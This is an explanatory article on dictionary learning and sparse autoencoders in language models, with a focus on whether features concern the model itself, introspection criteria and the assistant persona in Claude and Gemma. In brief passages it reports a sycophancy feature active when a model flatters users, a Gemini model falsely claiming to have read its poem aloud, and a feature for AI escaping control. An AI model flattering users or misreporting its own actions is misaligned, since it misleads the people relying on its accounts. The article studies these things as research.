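# Features about the model itself in dictionary-learning results

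## How dictionary learning finds features

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe a complicated signal as a sum of a few simple parts chosen from a large set. Since 2023 many researchers have applied it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Here the signal is the network's internal activity as it processes text, and the parts are called features. Most features researchers have examined correspond to something in the text or in the world, such as a famous bridge, a foreign language or a mistake in a computer program. Some appear to concern the model itself, such as its identity as an assistant, whether it can answer a question, or whether it is about to refuse. If that reading is right, these features could help researchers determine whether a model's statements about itself depend on anything inside it. Whether it is right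 depends largely on how researchers find and name features.

### Tokens, neurons and directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention carries information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The vectors a model computes between text and prediction are called its activations.

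Activations, the outputs of a model's artificial neurons, are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. When one is active, an observer can infer little about which of its triggers is present.

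A likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few of them are present at once, and few passages combine Korean with web requests. Superposition cannot be the only cause, since Bricken and colleagues also found neurons with mixed meanings in networks where it could not arise. But if the hypothesis is roughly correct, directions are a better unit of study than neurons.

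### The sparse autoencoder

To find the directions, researchers record a model's activations on a great deal of text and train a second, much simpler network on the recordings. This is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every feature j in the dictionary:

aⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · x + cⱼ)

Here wⱼ and cⱼ are learned weights, and the maximum turns every negative result into zero. The decoder stores a direction dⱼ for each feature. It adds the directions in proportion to their strengths, together with a constant vector b, to rebuild the original:

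x ≈ Σ aⱼdⱼ + b

A dictionary normally has many more directions than x has entries, so countless combinations of strengths could rebuild the same x. A sparsity penalty selects among them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. With every direction scaled to length one, their training minimised

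‖x − (Σ aⱼdⱼ + b)‖² + λ Σ aⱼ

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term adds a penalty equal to the total feature strength multiplied by λ, a coefficient the experimenter sets.

As a made-up example, let x = (2.1, 2.0, 3.1, 0.8), and suppose the dictionary has six features, three of which are active on this token.

| Part | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
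|---|---|---|---|
| "place name" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| "French text" | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3 | (0, 1.8, 2.4, 0) |
| "question" | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| constant b | | | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Sum | | | (2.1, 1.9, 3.1, 0.9) |

The sum misses x by 0.1 in two places, a squared error of 0.02. The strengths add up to 6, so at λ = 0.01 the total loss is 0.08. Switching off the "question" feature, with the other strengths unchanged, would lower the penalty by 0.01 but raise the squared error to 0.86, so keeping the feature gives a lower loss. At λ = 1, the loss is 6.02 with the feature and 5.86 without it, so switching it off gives a lower loss. The content of a dictionary therefore depends partly on how heavily its makers penalize strength.

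Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The training loss doesn't reward features for making sense to people, and Templeton and colleagues call it only a proxy for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

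### How a feature gets its label

The features in a trained dictionary are directions with numbers but no names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and look for what they share. With millions of features, language models have to do most of this labeling. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a description of a feature from samples of text on which it was active. A model then used only that description to predict how strong the feature would be on other samples, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The description "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, even though it sounds clear.

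Templeton and colleagues used a different test, in which Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated from 0 to 3 how well a proposed label fitted the text at about a thousand places where the feature was active. For four features picked because they were easy to interpret, the labels fitted very well where the feature was strongly active and less well where it was weakly active. They found it harder to measure whether a feature responds to *all* the text that its label covers.

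A feature's label may need to change as the feature is tested on more inputs. In one case, a feature responded to a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which suggested the label "Python typo". It also responded to similar typos in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to a typo in English prose, but it did respond to division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. The label "errors in code" fit all of these results, while the earlier labels fit the first example but not all the later ones.

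*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a feature's label as a hypothesis. The survey counts a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples. Correct predictions on new texts give stronger support, especially on hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts but lack the labeled property. The survey also cites a comparison by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights received, in several settings, interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. Plausible labels and good average scores are therefore possible even when the network has learned nothing.

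### Steering, ablation and attribution

These labels describe a correlation between a feature and some text. To learn what a feature does, researchers change its activation and observe the model's output.

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. In the form given in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the activation h becomes h + αd, where α sets how much of the direction d is added. Templeton and colleagues used a similar method, holding a feature's strength at a chosen value. When they set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural strength, Claude described itself as the bridge. Raising the code-error feature made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Setting the feature far below zero made it give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.

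Ablation means removing a feature, usually by setting its strength to zero, to see whether the model relied on it. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that responds to apostrophes. This lowered the logit for "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English, more than any other.

Ablating features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each feature. Attribution is a linear estimate of the same effect that takes less compute. The researcher picks an output, such as the logit for one word minus the logit for another, and computes its gradient g, the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation vector. The attribution of feature j is then aⱼ(g · dⱼ). In the example above, if g = (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0), the "French text" feature has an attribution of 3 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1.5, so removing it should lower the chosen output by about 1.5. The estimate is inexact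 because the rest of the network is not linear. In the case studies where Templeton and colleagues computed both, attribution and ablation correlated at 0.8.

Either measure can pick out features that ranking by activation strength misses. In one prompt, John says that he wants to be alone, and the model has to predict the next word after "John feels". The features with the largest effect on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Ranking by average activation strength favored less informative features, including one for the word "alone" itself.

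Experiments that edit features can mislead. If an experimenter replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and edits that, the output also changes because of what the reconstruction left out. To correct for this, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe adding the missing part back, so that only the chosen feature differs. They also warn that steering can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so a successful edit may not show how the model normally works. Ablation can miss a feature the model does use, because removing it may change nothing if another pathway carries the same information.

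### Transcoders, crosscoders and two kinds of model

An SAE describes activations at one point in a network, whereas a transcoder approximates the computation of an MLP. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, it takes the MLP's input and reproduces its output as a sparse sum of features. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes both these per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders, which predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It learns one dictionary for several sets of activations, which may come from different layers or models, and so shows which features they share.

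Researchers often compare a base model with a post-trained one. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of its training text. Post-training is the further training that turns it into an assistant, with a characteristic manner and a fixed format for conversations. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, which compares the two versions of Google's Gemma 2, avoids the official conversation format because it often breaks the base model. Claude 3 Sonnet is post-trained, but Templeton and colleagues fitted their dictionaries to activations on text that included no conversations in Claude's format, so any feature they found that responds to the assistant's role was learned from other kinds of text.

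### What a dictionary leaves out or distorts

No existing dictionary is complete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary, which has 34 million entries. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimate that isolating a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take on the order of a billion working features, and 65% of the entries in their largest dictionary were never active across a sample of ten million tokens. Failing to find a feature for a property is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

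Enlarging the dictionary adds features and also changes the existing ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, an effect known as feature splitting. Features can also merge. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained another SAE on the directions of an existing one and found that an "Einstein" feature broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages such compounds because it penalizes one active "blue square" feature less than separate "blue" and "square" features. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

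Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" also carried the information about its first letter. When the researchers ablated that feature, the model's preference for the answer S dropped sharply. When they removed the first-letter component from the feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared. The sparsity penalty is again the cause. Every "short" begins with S, so using one feature for both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The researchers found absorption in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. An inactive S feature is therefore not good evidence that the model failed to register the letter.

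Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can still divide a model's activity into different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features were shared across runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more agreement in a smaller case. Across 96 dictionaries of about 16,000 features trained on the older model GPT-2, the average feature had a close match in roughly three quarters of the other runs. The features that almost always recurred accounted for most of the dictionaries' performance on reconstruction and prediction. Those that almost never recurred tended to track surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, though as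 a group they occupied much the same region of activation space across runs. The instability is therefore not pure noise, but a finding that rests on one feature from one dictionary needs to be checked against another dictionary.

What activates a feature may not match what it does downstream, and this is the limitation that bears most directly on labels. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what it adds to the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat these as distinct operations, either of which may be interpretable without the other. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both in Gemma 2. One feature responded reliably to the word "primary", but moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". Another promoted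 forms of the word "hair", but the tokens that activated it most strongly did not overlap with those it promoted most. Few features scored high on both measures. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful, so the usual practice of choosing features by their activating texts had been selecting many that were unsuitable for steering.

These cautions apply especially to features whose labels mention the model. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to dialogue with an assistant, but people also write about assistants, so the feature may represent that subject rather than the model itself. Researchers have found features in other models that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. These may track how famous a name is, which doesn't depend on whether the model has learned anything about who or what it refers to.

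## What it takes for a feature to be about the model

Suppose a feature is active whenever a prompt contains an unfamiliar name. A user asks a chatbot which sport Tobias Wrenfield plays (there is no such person), and the feature's strength rises on the surname. The label "unknown person" would fit, but it leaves open what the feature represents. There are at least three readings:

- "This name is rare."
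- "I cannot recall facts about this person."
- "The next words should decline to answer."

A feature that activates on questions about rare names could represent the rarity of the name, the model's failure to recall anything about it, or the apology the model is about to output. In ordinary conversation these occur together, because rare names are mostly those a model has learned little about, and a well-trained assistant declines to answer questions about them. The passages that activate the feature most strongly therefore fit all three readings. On the rarity reading, the feature is world-directed, meaning that its best explanation refers to the text or to what the text describes. On the recall reading, it is self-directed, meaning that its best explanation refers to the model's own identity, knowledge, confidence or behavior. The output reading falls between them, since a feature can push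 a model toward an apology without representing the apology as something the model is doing.

### The network, the character and the answer

The sentence "The model does not know who Wrenfield is" is ambiguous. "The model" could mean the network (an architecture with its trained weights), the Assistant (the character whose lines the network writes in a chat), or the answer in progress (one run of the network on one conversation).

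In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) treat the network and the Assistant as very different kinds of entity, related roughly as an author is to a character. On their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training refines one of them. What a character knows can differ from what the network has stored. A network that can recall Napoleon's birthplace can also write dialogue for a medieval monk who has never heard of him. An "I don't know" feature that is active during the monk's reply would correctly describe the monk, even though the network has the fact stored.

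The Assistant's self-descriptions can be wrong about the network too. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute this wording to the human characters the network learned from. They also point to features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active on text in which people show those traits. Adding these features to the activations produces the same traits in the Assistant, so a feature can shape the Assistant's behavior without being specific to the Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) concludes that when models recognize their own writing, they are really recognizing the Assistant. In its experiments, researchers gave a model different characters to play and tested which texts each character would claim as its own.

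In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) draw finer divisions to ask where a mind in a language model would be, if there were one. They consider the model, the hardware that runs it, the "virtual instance" (the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware), and the thread, which continues even if a different model takes over midway. They favor the virtual instance, along with two views based on characters. One of their reasons is that attention carries much more than the transcript from token to token. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to it. A plan to decline a question could persist in the same way. It would be part of the model's state while answering, unlike its stored facts, which stay the same throughout the conversation.

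Researchers can test whether an internal direction depends on the character the model is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks and estimated from its choices how much it favored each task. They then trained a probe, a simple model that reads a chosen property from activations, to predict these values. When the model played the default Assistant, the probe scored responses that fulfilled benign requests 4.52 higher than responses that fulfilled harmful ones. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful responses 1.15 higher. A comparison probe, trained on a separate text-encoding model that read the same conversations, still scored the benign responses 1.01 higher, so the content of the text does not easily explain the reversal. The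 direction seems to track what the current character favors. This does not show that it represents the character's preferences, because a person can find ice cream delicious without thinking about their own tastes.

### What each reading predicts

To separate the readings of the name feature, researchers need cases in which rarity, recall and declining do not coincide.

| Case | "This name is rare" | "I cannot recall facts about this person" | "The next words should decline" |
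|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name, and the model recalls the facts | active | inactive | inactive |
| Common name, nothing recalled, and the instructions demand a guess | inactive | active | inactive |
| Famous name in a request the model refuses as harmful | inactive | inactive | active |
| Researchers raise the feature's strength on a famous name | the model treats the person as obscure | the model rates its own knowledge as low, in any answer format | the model declines, but rates its knowledge as before |

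Another prompt can separate two versions of the recall reading. If it states that Wrenfield is a rower and then asks for his sport, the model can answer although it has no stored facts about him. A feature for "nothing in memory" should then stay active, while a feature for "I cannot answer" should not.

The real feature may not match any column. Its encoder could respond to rarity while its decoder promotes an apology. The label "the model does not know this person" would then fit both the texts that activate the feature and the effects of steering with it, though nothing in the feature concerns knowledge. The weights give some evidence of what a feature responds to and what it promotes. Liu and Deng compared encoder weights with the model's input vocabulary and decoder weights with its output vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that recognize particular input tokens were common in early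 layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. The share of features that promote particular output tokens rose from near zero to more than half in the final layer. These comparisons can support the view that a feature responds to rarity or promotes certain outputs, but a recall feature need not line up with any particular token in either vocabulary.

### Representing uncertainty and being uncertain

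Philosophers have asked what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, groups many of their answers under two kinds of principle. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. According to use principles, it represents whatever it directs later processing and behavior toward. Labeling a feature from the texts that activate it relies on information principles, while steering experiments rely on use principles. Most theorists think neither kind is enough alone, which is a reason to distrust a label based on only one kind of evidence.

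Chalmers argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something true or false, such as that Wrenfield plays tennis, and an attitude is a stance toward it, such as belief, desire or credence (degree of belief). The eventual aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. Sparse autoencoders mostly identify concepts, which don't determine the proposition or the attitude toward it. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. Similarly, active features for "recall" and "Wrenfield" don't establish that the model is representing the proposition that it cannot recall anything about Wrenfield. Chalmers suggests that probes that detect which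 concepts a model has combined might help researchers identify propositions.

Some features may not represent anything. Researchers use the label "sycophancy" for a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that is active when the model flatters its user. But as Chalmers points out, a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to a disposition instead. He adds that a feature might encode the model's uncertainty.

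A labeling procedure could give the name "uncertainty" to very different features. One might represent the concept and be active on any text about doubt. Another might represent the proposition that the model is uncertain. A third might *be* the model's uncertainty, in the sense that it sets a low credence on "Wrenfield plays tennis". Only the second feature would be about the model. The third would be a state of the model, but its subject matter would be tennis.

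### Why varying with a state is not representing it

Varying with an internal state is also not enough to make a feature about that state. Every layer of a network computes its output from earlier activations, so every feature varies with some internal state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a model that classifies the sentiment of a text. The model uses its own activations to do so, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

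Two conditions have been proposed as necessary for a model's self-reports, its statements about its own states, abilities or reasons, to count as introspection in a strong sense. Privileged access requires that the report depend on internal states that the input text alone does not reveal. Second-order computation requires that the report come from a second-order representation, which is an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system.

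A model's statement "I don't know who Wrenfield is" is weak evidence of privileged access, because an outsider with a list of word frequencies could have predicted it. Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input could match models on some published tests of self-report. They also cite a stricter proposal by Song and colleagues, which requires a model's self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

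A model can have privileged access without second-order computation. Binder and colleagues trained models that predicted their own behavior better than other models could. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could do this by working out the answer it would give and then identifying the property it was asked to predict. An observer cannot recover that answer from the prompt, but no step requires the model to represent its own state.

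Singh and colleagues describe a system that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm (length) of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. If tampering usually lengthens the vectors, the printed reports will be mostly accurate, and they will depend on an internal state. But the rule only connects a long vector to a sentence, and it could work the same way if the sentence were "hello". To explain what the rule lacks, they use a distinction from programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They also borrow an example associated with the philosopher William Ramsey. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, but that alone gives little reason to call it a representation. Calling it one explains something further only if the rest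 of the device relies on the strip in place of the temperature itself.

An appendix to the paper lists three properties that would be stronger evidence, though not proof, that a state is about the model's own processing. They are easiest to understand when applied to the name feature.

The feature should be active across the range of cases that its proposed meaning covers. If it represents "I cannot recall this", it should be active when the model cannot recall dates and book titles, as well as people. A feature with a narrower meaning can be active in fewer kinds of cases.

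Later processing should use the feature as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge an answer or set a confidence rating.

What a feature represents should also be separable from the cue that activates it. For the norm rule, a researcher would examine long vectors without tampering and tampering without long vectors. To separate the model's ability to recall facts about a name from the name's rarity, they would examine rare names the model can recall facts about and common names it can't.

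Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four criteria for a similar purpose. In its experiments, Lindsey adds a vector for a known concept to a model's activations, a method called concept injection, and asks the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey counts a self-report as evidence of introspective awareness if it meets all four criteria.

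Accuracy means that the model's description of its own state is true. Grounding means that the description causally depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to is accurate but not grounded. Internality means that the state influences the description within the network, not through text the model has already written. If a steered model infers its obsession from several sentences it has written about bridges, its report lacks internality.

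Metacognitive representation, the last criterion, means that the model registers a fact about its own state before or while reporting it, rather than simply converting the state into words. In Lindsey's thought experiment, an experimenter stimulates neurons that push a model toward the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love" because that word has become the most likely one. The sentence may be true and may depend on the stimulated state, but the model need not have recognized anything about itself before completing it. Similarly, on the output reading of the name feature, the feature simply makes "I don't know" more likely, and the resulting sentence can be accurate without reporting anything the model had registered.

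Lindsey tries to avoid this problem by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. An impulse to say "love" does not by itself produce the word "yes", so he argues that the model must also represent something else, perhaps only that the thought is unusual. He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he has not demonstrated a metacognitive representation.

His criteria only partly overlap with those of Singh and colleagues. "I don't know who Wrenfield is" could depend on a failed recall inside the network, which would make it grounded and internal, and still be predictable from the rarity of the name. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same whether or not the experimenter adds a vector. The remaining dispute is about the last criterion. Singh and colleagues suspect that models detect only that something is irregular, since models also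 reported injected thoughts when the experimenters had changed only the prompt.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection. They take the last criterion to rule out only a direct mapping from the disturbance to the answer. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked three open models to name the position or answer "none". When they reset a small group of attention heads (which move information between positions) to the values they have without the injection, the models largely stopped naming positions, even when other heads supplied the location. So a separate step seems to control whether the model reports anything.

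They also tested an explanation much like the norm rule by replacing the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, which should work equally well if only length matters. With random vectors, the three models named the right position in 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of trials, compared with about 48%, 72% and 84% for concept vectors in the same format. The size of the disturbance alone therefore doesn't explain the reports. However, the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best, and a detector for particular kinds of content would also ignore random vectors. Zou and colleagues also call their evidence for the last criterion indirect.

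### Less demanding accounts of self-knowledge

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. This definition doesn't require an internal monitor. They asked Google's Gemini models about their own workings. One wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times, which is false and probably copied from the way people describe writing. Another correctly estimated from the style of its recent responses that its sampling temperature, a setting for how random its word choices are, was low. Comșa and Shanahan accept the temperature estimate as a minimal case of introspection, but Lindsey's internality criterion excludes it because the evidence passed through the model's text.

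Their definition resembles inferential accounts of human self-knowledge, which hold that people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. Singh and colleagues attribute one such account to the philosopher Peter Carruthers. They place it in the same family as Alex Byrne's "transparent" procedure, in which a person answers "Do I believe that it is raining?" by considering whether it is raining. On both accounts, people come to know their own minds indirectly. Singh and colleagues criticize claims of a dedicated capacity to inspect internal states, and they grant that the inferential account is easier to satisfy.

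On either account, a model could know its own limits without any self-directed feature. It could infer from the rarity of Wrenfield's name, and from general knowledge about language models, that it probably has no facts about him. This inference would rely partly on a world-directed feature for rarity. The model could also attempt the question and treat the lack of a strong candidate answer as evidence that it doesn't know. Failure to find a feature for "I cannot recall this" would therefore count against a dedicated monitor, but not against these kinds of self-knowledge.

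The functional reply starts from what a state does. Comșa and Shanahan cite Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection as a process that represents a system's current mental states in a way the system can use to control its behavior. If a state rises and falls with the reliability of a model's answers, and the model relies on it to decide whether to answer, the state does much of what people expect self-knowledge to do. It may count as self-knowledge even if no separate component monitors it.

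Models appear to have states of this kind. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Confidence measured in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of alternative explanations. In Gemma 3 27B, they built a steering vector from the average difference between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, all answered correctly. Steering toward high confidence reduced abstention, and steering the other way increased it.

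This shows that the direction influences the decision to answer, but the vector may partly encode an inclination to answer, because the researchers chose the trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues also allow for first-order accounts, in which confidence comes directly from generating the answer. Supporters of the functional reply can accept such an account as long as the state tracks reliability and controls behavior for that reason. Singh and colleagues treat a state's use in hedging or control as evidence of a second-order representation, but not as proof.

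### Tests in order of strength

Each test in the following list rules out explanations that the earlier ones allow.

1. The feature is active when a prompt asks the model about itself, as in "Do you know who Wrenfield is?" This establishes only that it correlates with such questions.

2. It is inactive on close variants about someone else, such as "Does Maria know who Wrenfield is?" A feature for the general topic of ignorance would respond to both.

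3. It follows the internal state when the usual cues point the other way. The name feature should be inactive for rare names the model can recall facts about and active for common names it cannot, and it should predict recall better than a classifier that sees only the prompt.

4. It changes when the model changes and the question does not. Researchers could train one copy of a network on many uninformative mentions of Wrenfield and another on equally many mentions that give his sport. A rarity feature should weaken in both copies, and a recall feature only in the copy that learned the sport. Giving the model a different character to play would help separate the network's knowledge from the character's.

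5. Steering or ablating the feature changes several behaviors that depend on self-knowledge, such as hedging, numerical confidence ratings and the choice between answering and looking something up. A feature that only promotes apologies should have a much narrower effect.

6. The feature has a causal role in accurate self-reports that the input cannot explain. With the text held fixed, changing the underlying state should change the feature, and through it the report, without passing through words the model has already written. Researchers should also be able to disable the report while leaving the underlying state and its ordinary work intact. Singh and colleagues regard that separation as the most testable sign of a second-order representation, though not as part of its definition.

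## Features that respond when a model is asked about itself

The easiest way to look for features about the model itself is to ask a model about itself and record which features become active. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet four questions in the format it uses for conversations: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" They took the features that were most active across the four questions, removed any that also responded to "What is the weather today?", and reported twelve of the rest, all from the smallest of their three dictionaries.

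| Feature | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 1M/620196 | "I'm fine" and other positive but insincere replies to "How are you?" |
| 1M/885402 | Ghosts, souls, angels and other non-physical beings |
| 1M/1040281 | "He", "she" or "his" used for a robot or an AI |
| 1M/566660 | Androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings |
| 1M/504281 | AI that becomes self-aware, escapes control and threatens humanity |
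| 1M/109078 | Entrapment or confinement, for instance in a bottle |
| 1M/194792 | Statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency |
| 1M/626060 | "I", "me" and other words by which speakers refer to themselves |
| 1M/17167 | Quotation marks and reported speech |
| 1M/468028 | Negation and absence |
| 1M/383983 | Employees doing a service job |
| 1M/579238 | Fictional characters who realize they are fictional and break the fourth wall |

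Templeton and colleagues concluded that Claude's representation of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. They warned that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply that Claude has malicious goals, and that active features for consciousness do not imply that it is conscious. They were unsure how Claude uses these features but suggested some harmless possibilities. Claude might need emotion features to tell a user that it has no emotions, or a feature for harmful AI to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless. They mentioned the idea that Claude identifies very slightly with violent fictional AIs, but only as an example of a claim that future work could test.

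### One control question

Unlike the other four questions, the weather question contains no "you" or "your", doesn't ask about a state of mind, and has no stock polite answer. A feature that responds to any of these differences passes the filter. The "I'm fine" feature probably passed because "How are you doing?" invites that reply from anyone, and the feature might be just as active when one neighbor asks another the same question in a novel. Better controls would change only the subject of the question, as in "What is it like to be a bat?" or "How does Alexa feel?"

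The upcoming answer may also activate features. If Claude is about to write that it is an AI and has no feelings, it needs to represent AI, negation and machines without consciousness, all of which are in the table. A model writing a robot's lines in a film script would need the same features. The first-person feature comes closest to self-reference, but it responds to whoever is speaking. Most of the twelve features represent general concepts about the world that Claude applies to itself, much as a person might apply the concept "left-handed" to themselves.

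The dictionary's training text made this outcome more likely because it included no conversations in Claude's format. If Claude has a direction that it uses only when it speaks as the Assistant, the autoencoder was unlikely to learn a feature for it. The direction's activity would then be spread over features learned from other text or left in the reconstruction error. So the survey, which also covered only the middle layer, could easily have missed a feature specific to Claude. The prominence of robots and ghosts partly reflects which concepts the dictionary contained.

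### The "assistant" feature

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features that were active across many conversations, whatever the question. Several concerned dialogue or chatbots. The most consistent was 1M/80091, which they labeled "Dialogue speakers / assistants". The example texts that activate it most strongly include a job interview, a game character's lines and a script with speakers named "Host" and "Secretary". They speculated that the feature plays an important part in representing Claude's assistant persona.

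To test this, they held the feature at minus two times its highest observed strength and asked, "Who are you?" Normally Claude replied that it was an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic. With the feature held at that value, Claude replied, "I am a person who is here to help you."

The result is good evidence that the direction can affect how Claude describes itself, though it is only one example. It is weaker evidence about the feature's normal role, because a feature's strength is never negative in ordinary use, and a negative setting may produce activations that never otherwise occur. Ablating the feature would have tested more directly whether Claude relies on it.

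The changed answer also doesn't match the label very well. The interviewer and the secretary in the activating texts are human, so those texts give no evidence that the feature distinguishes AIs from people. Claude also still offered to help, so it kept some behavior typical of an assistant. One possible explanation is that the feature signals to later layers that the text is a scripted exchange with an assistant. Without that signal, the model may treat "Who are you?" as part of an ordinary conversation, where the person answering is nearly always human. If so, the feature affects what the model says about itself without representing the model.

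*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona of language models, the Assistant, to a single direction in activation space. This direction appears to encode both the Assistant's properties and the character archetypes it draws on. A model's position along it can shift when a prompt deliberately pushes the model away from the Assistant, and also during some natural conversations.

### The Assistant compared with other characters

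Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, used dictionaries for three layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, to compare its features in three settings. In the first, the model answered emotional messages as itself. In the second, it answered as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories about emotional characters. The researchers recorded features on the tokens between turns and on the words "you" and "I", and kept 529 that were active often enough and differed between settings. They then steered with each feature in both directions and had a language model describe the effects.

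Fifteen of the 529 features made the output more like the Assistant's. Some added habits, such as offering help or comforting the user. Others changed what a character said it was. Feature 2575 in layer 9 made characters describe themselves as artificial, and feature 794 in layer 22 introduced the idea of Gemma as a language model made by Google.

These features remained partly active when the model played someone else. Depending on the persona, feature 2575 was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples and feature 794 in 11% to 67.7%. In stories, feature 794 and the features for the Assistant's habits were active in at most 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a roleplay persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story lacks that core.

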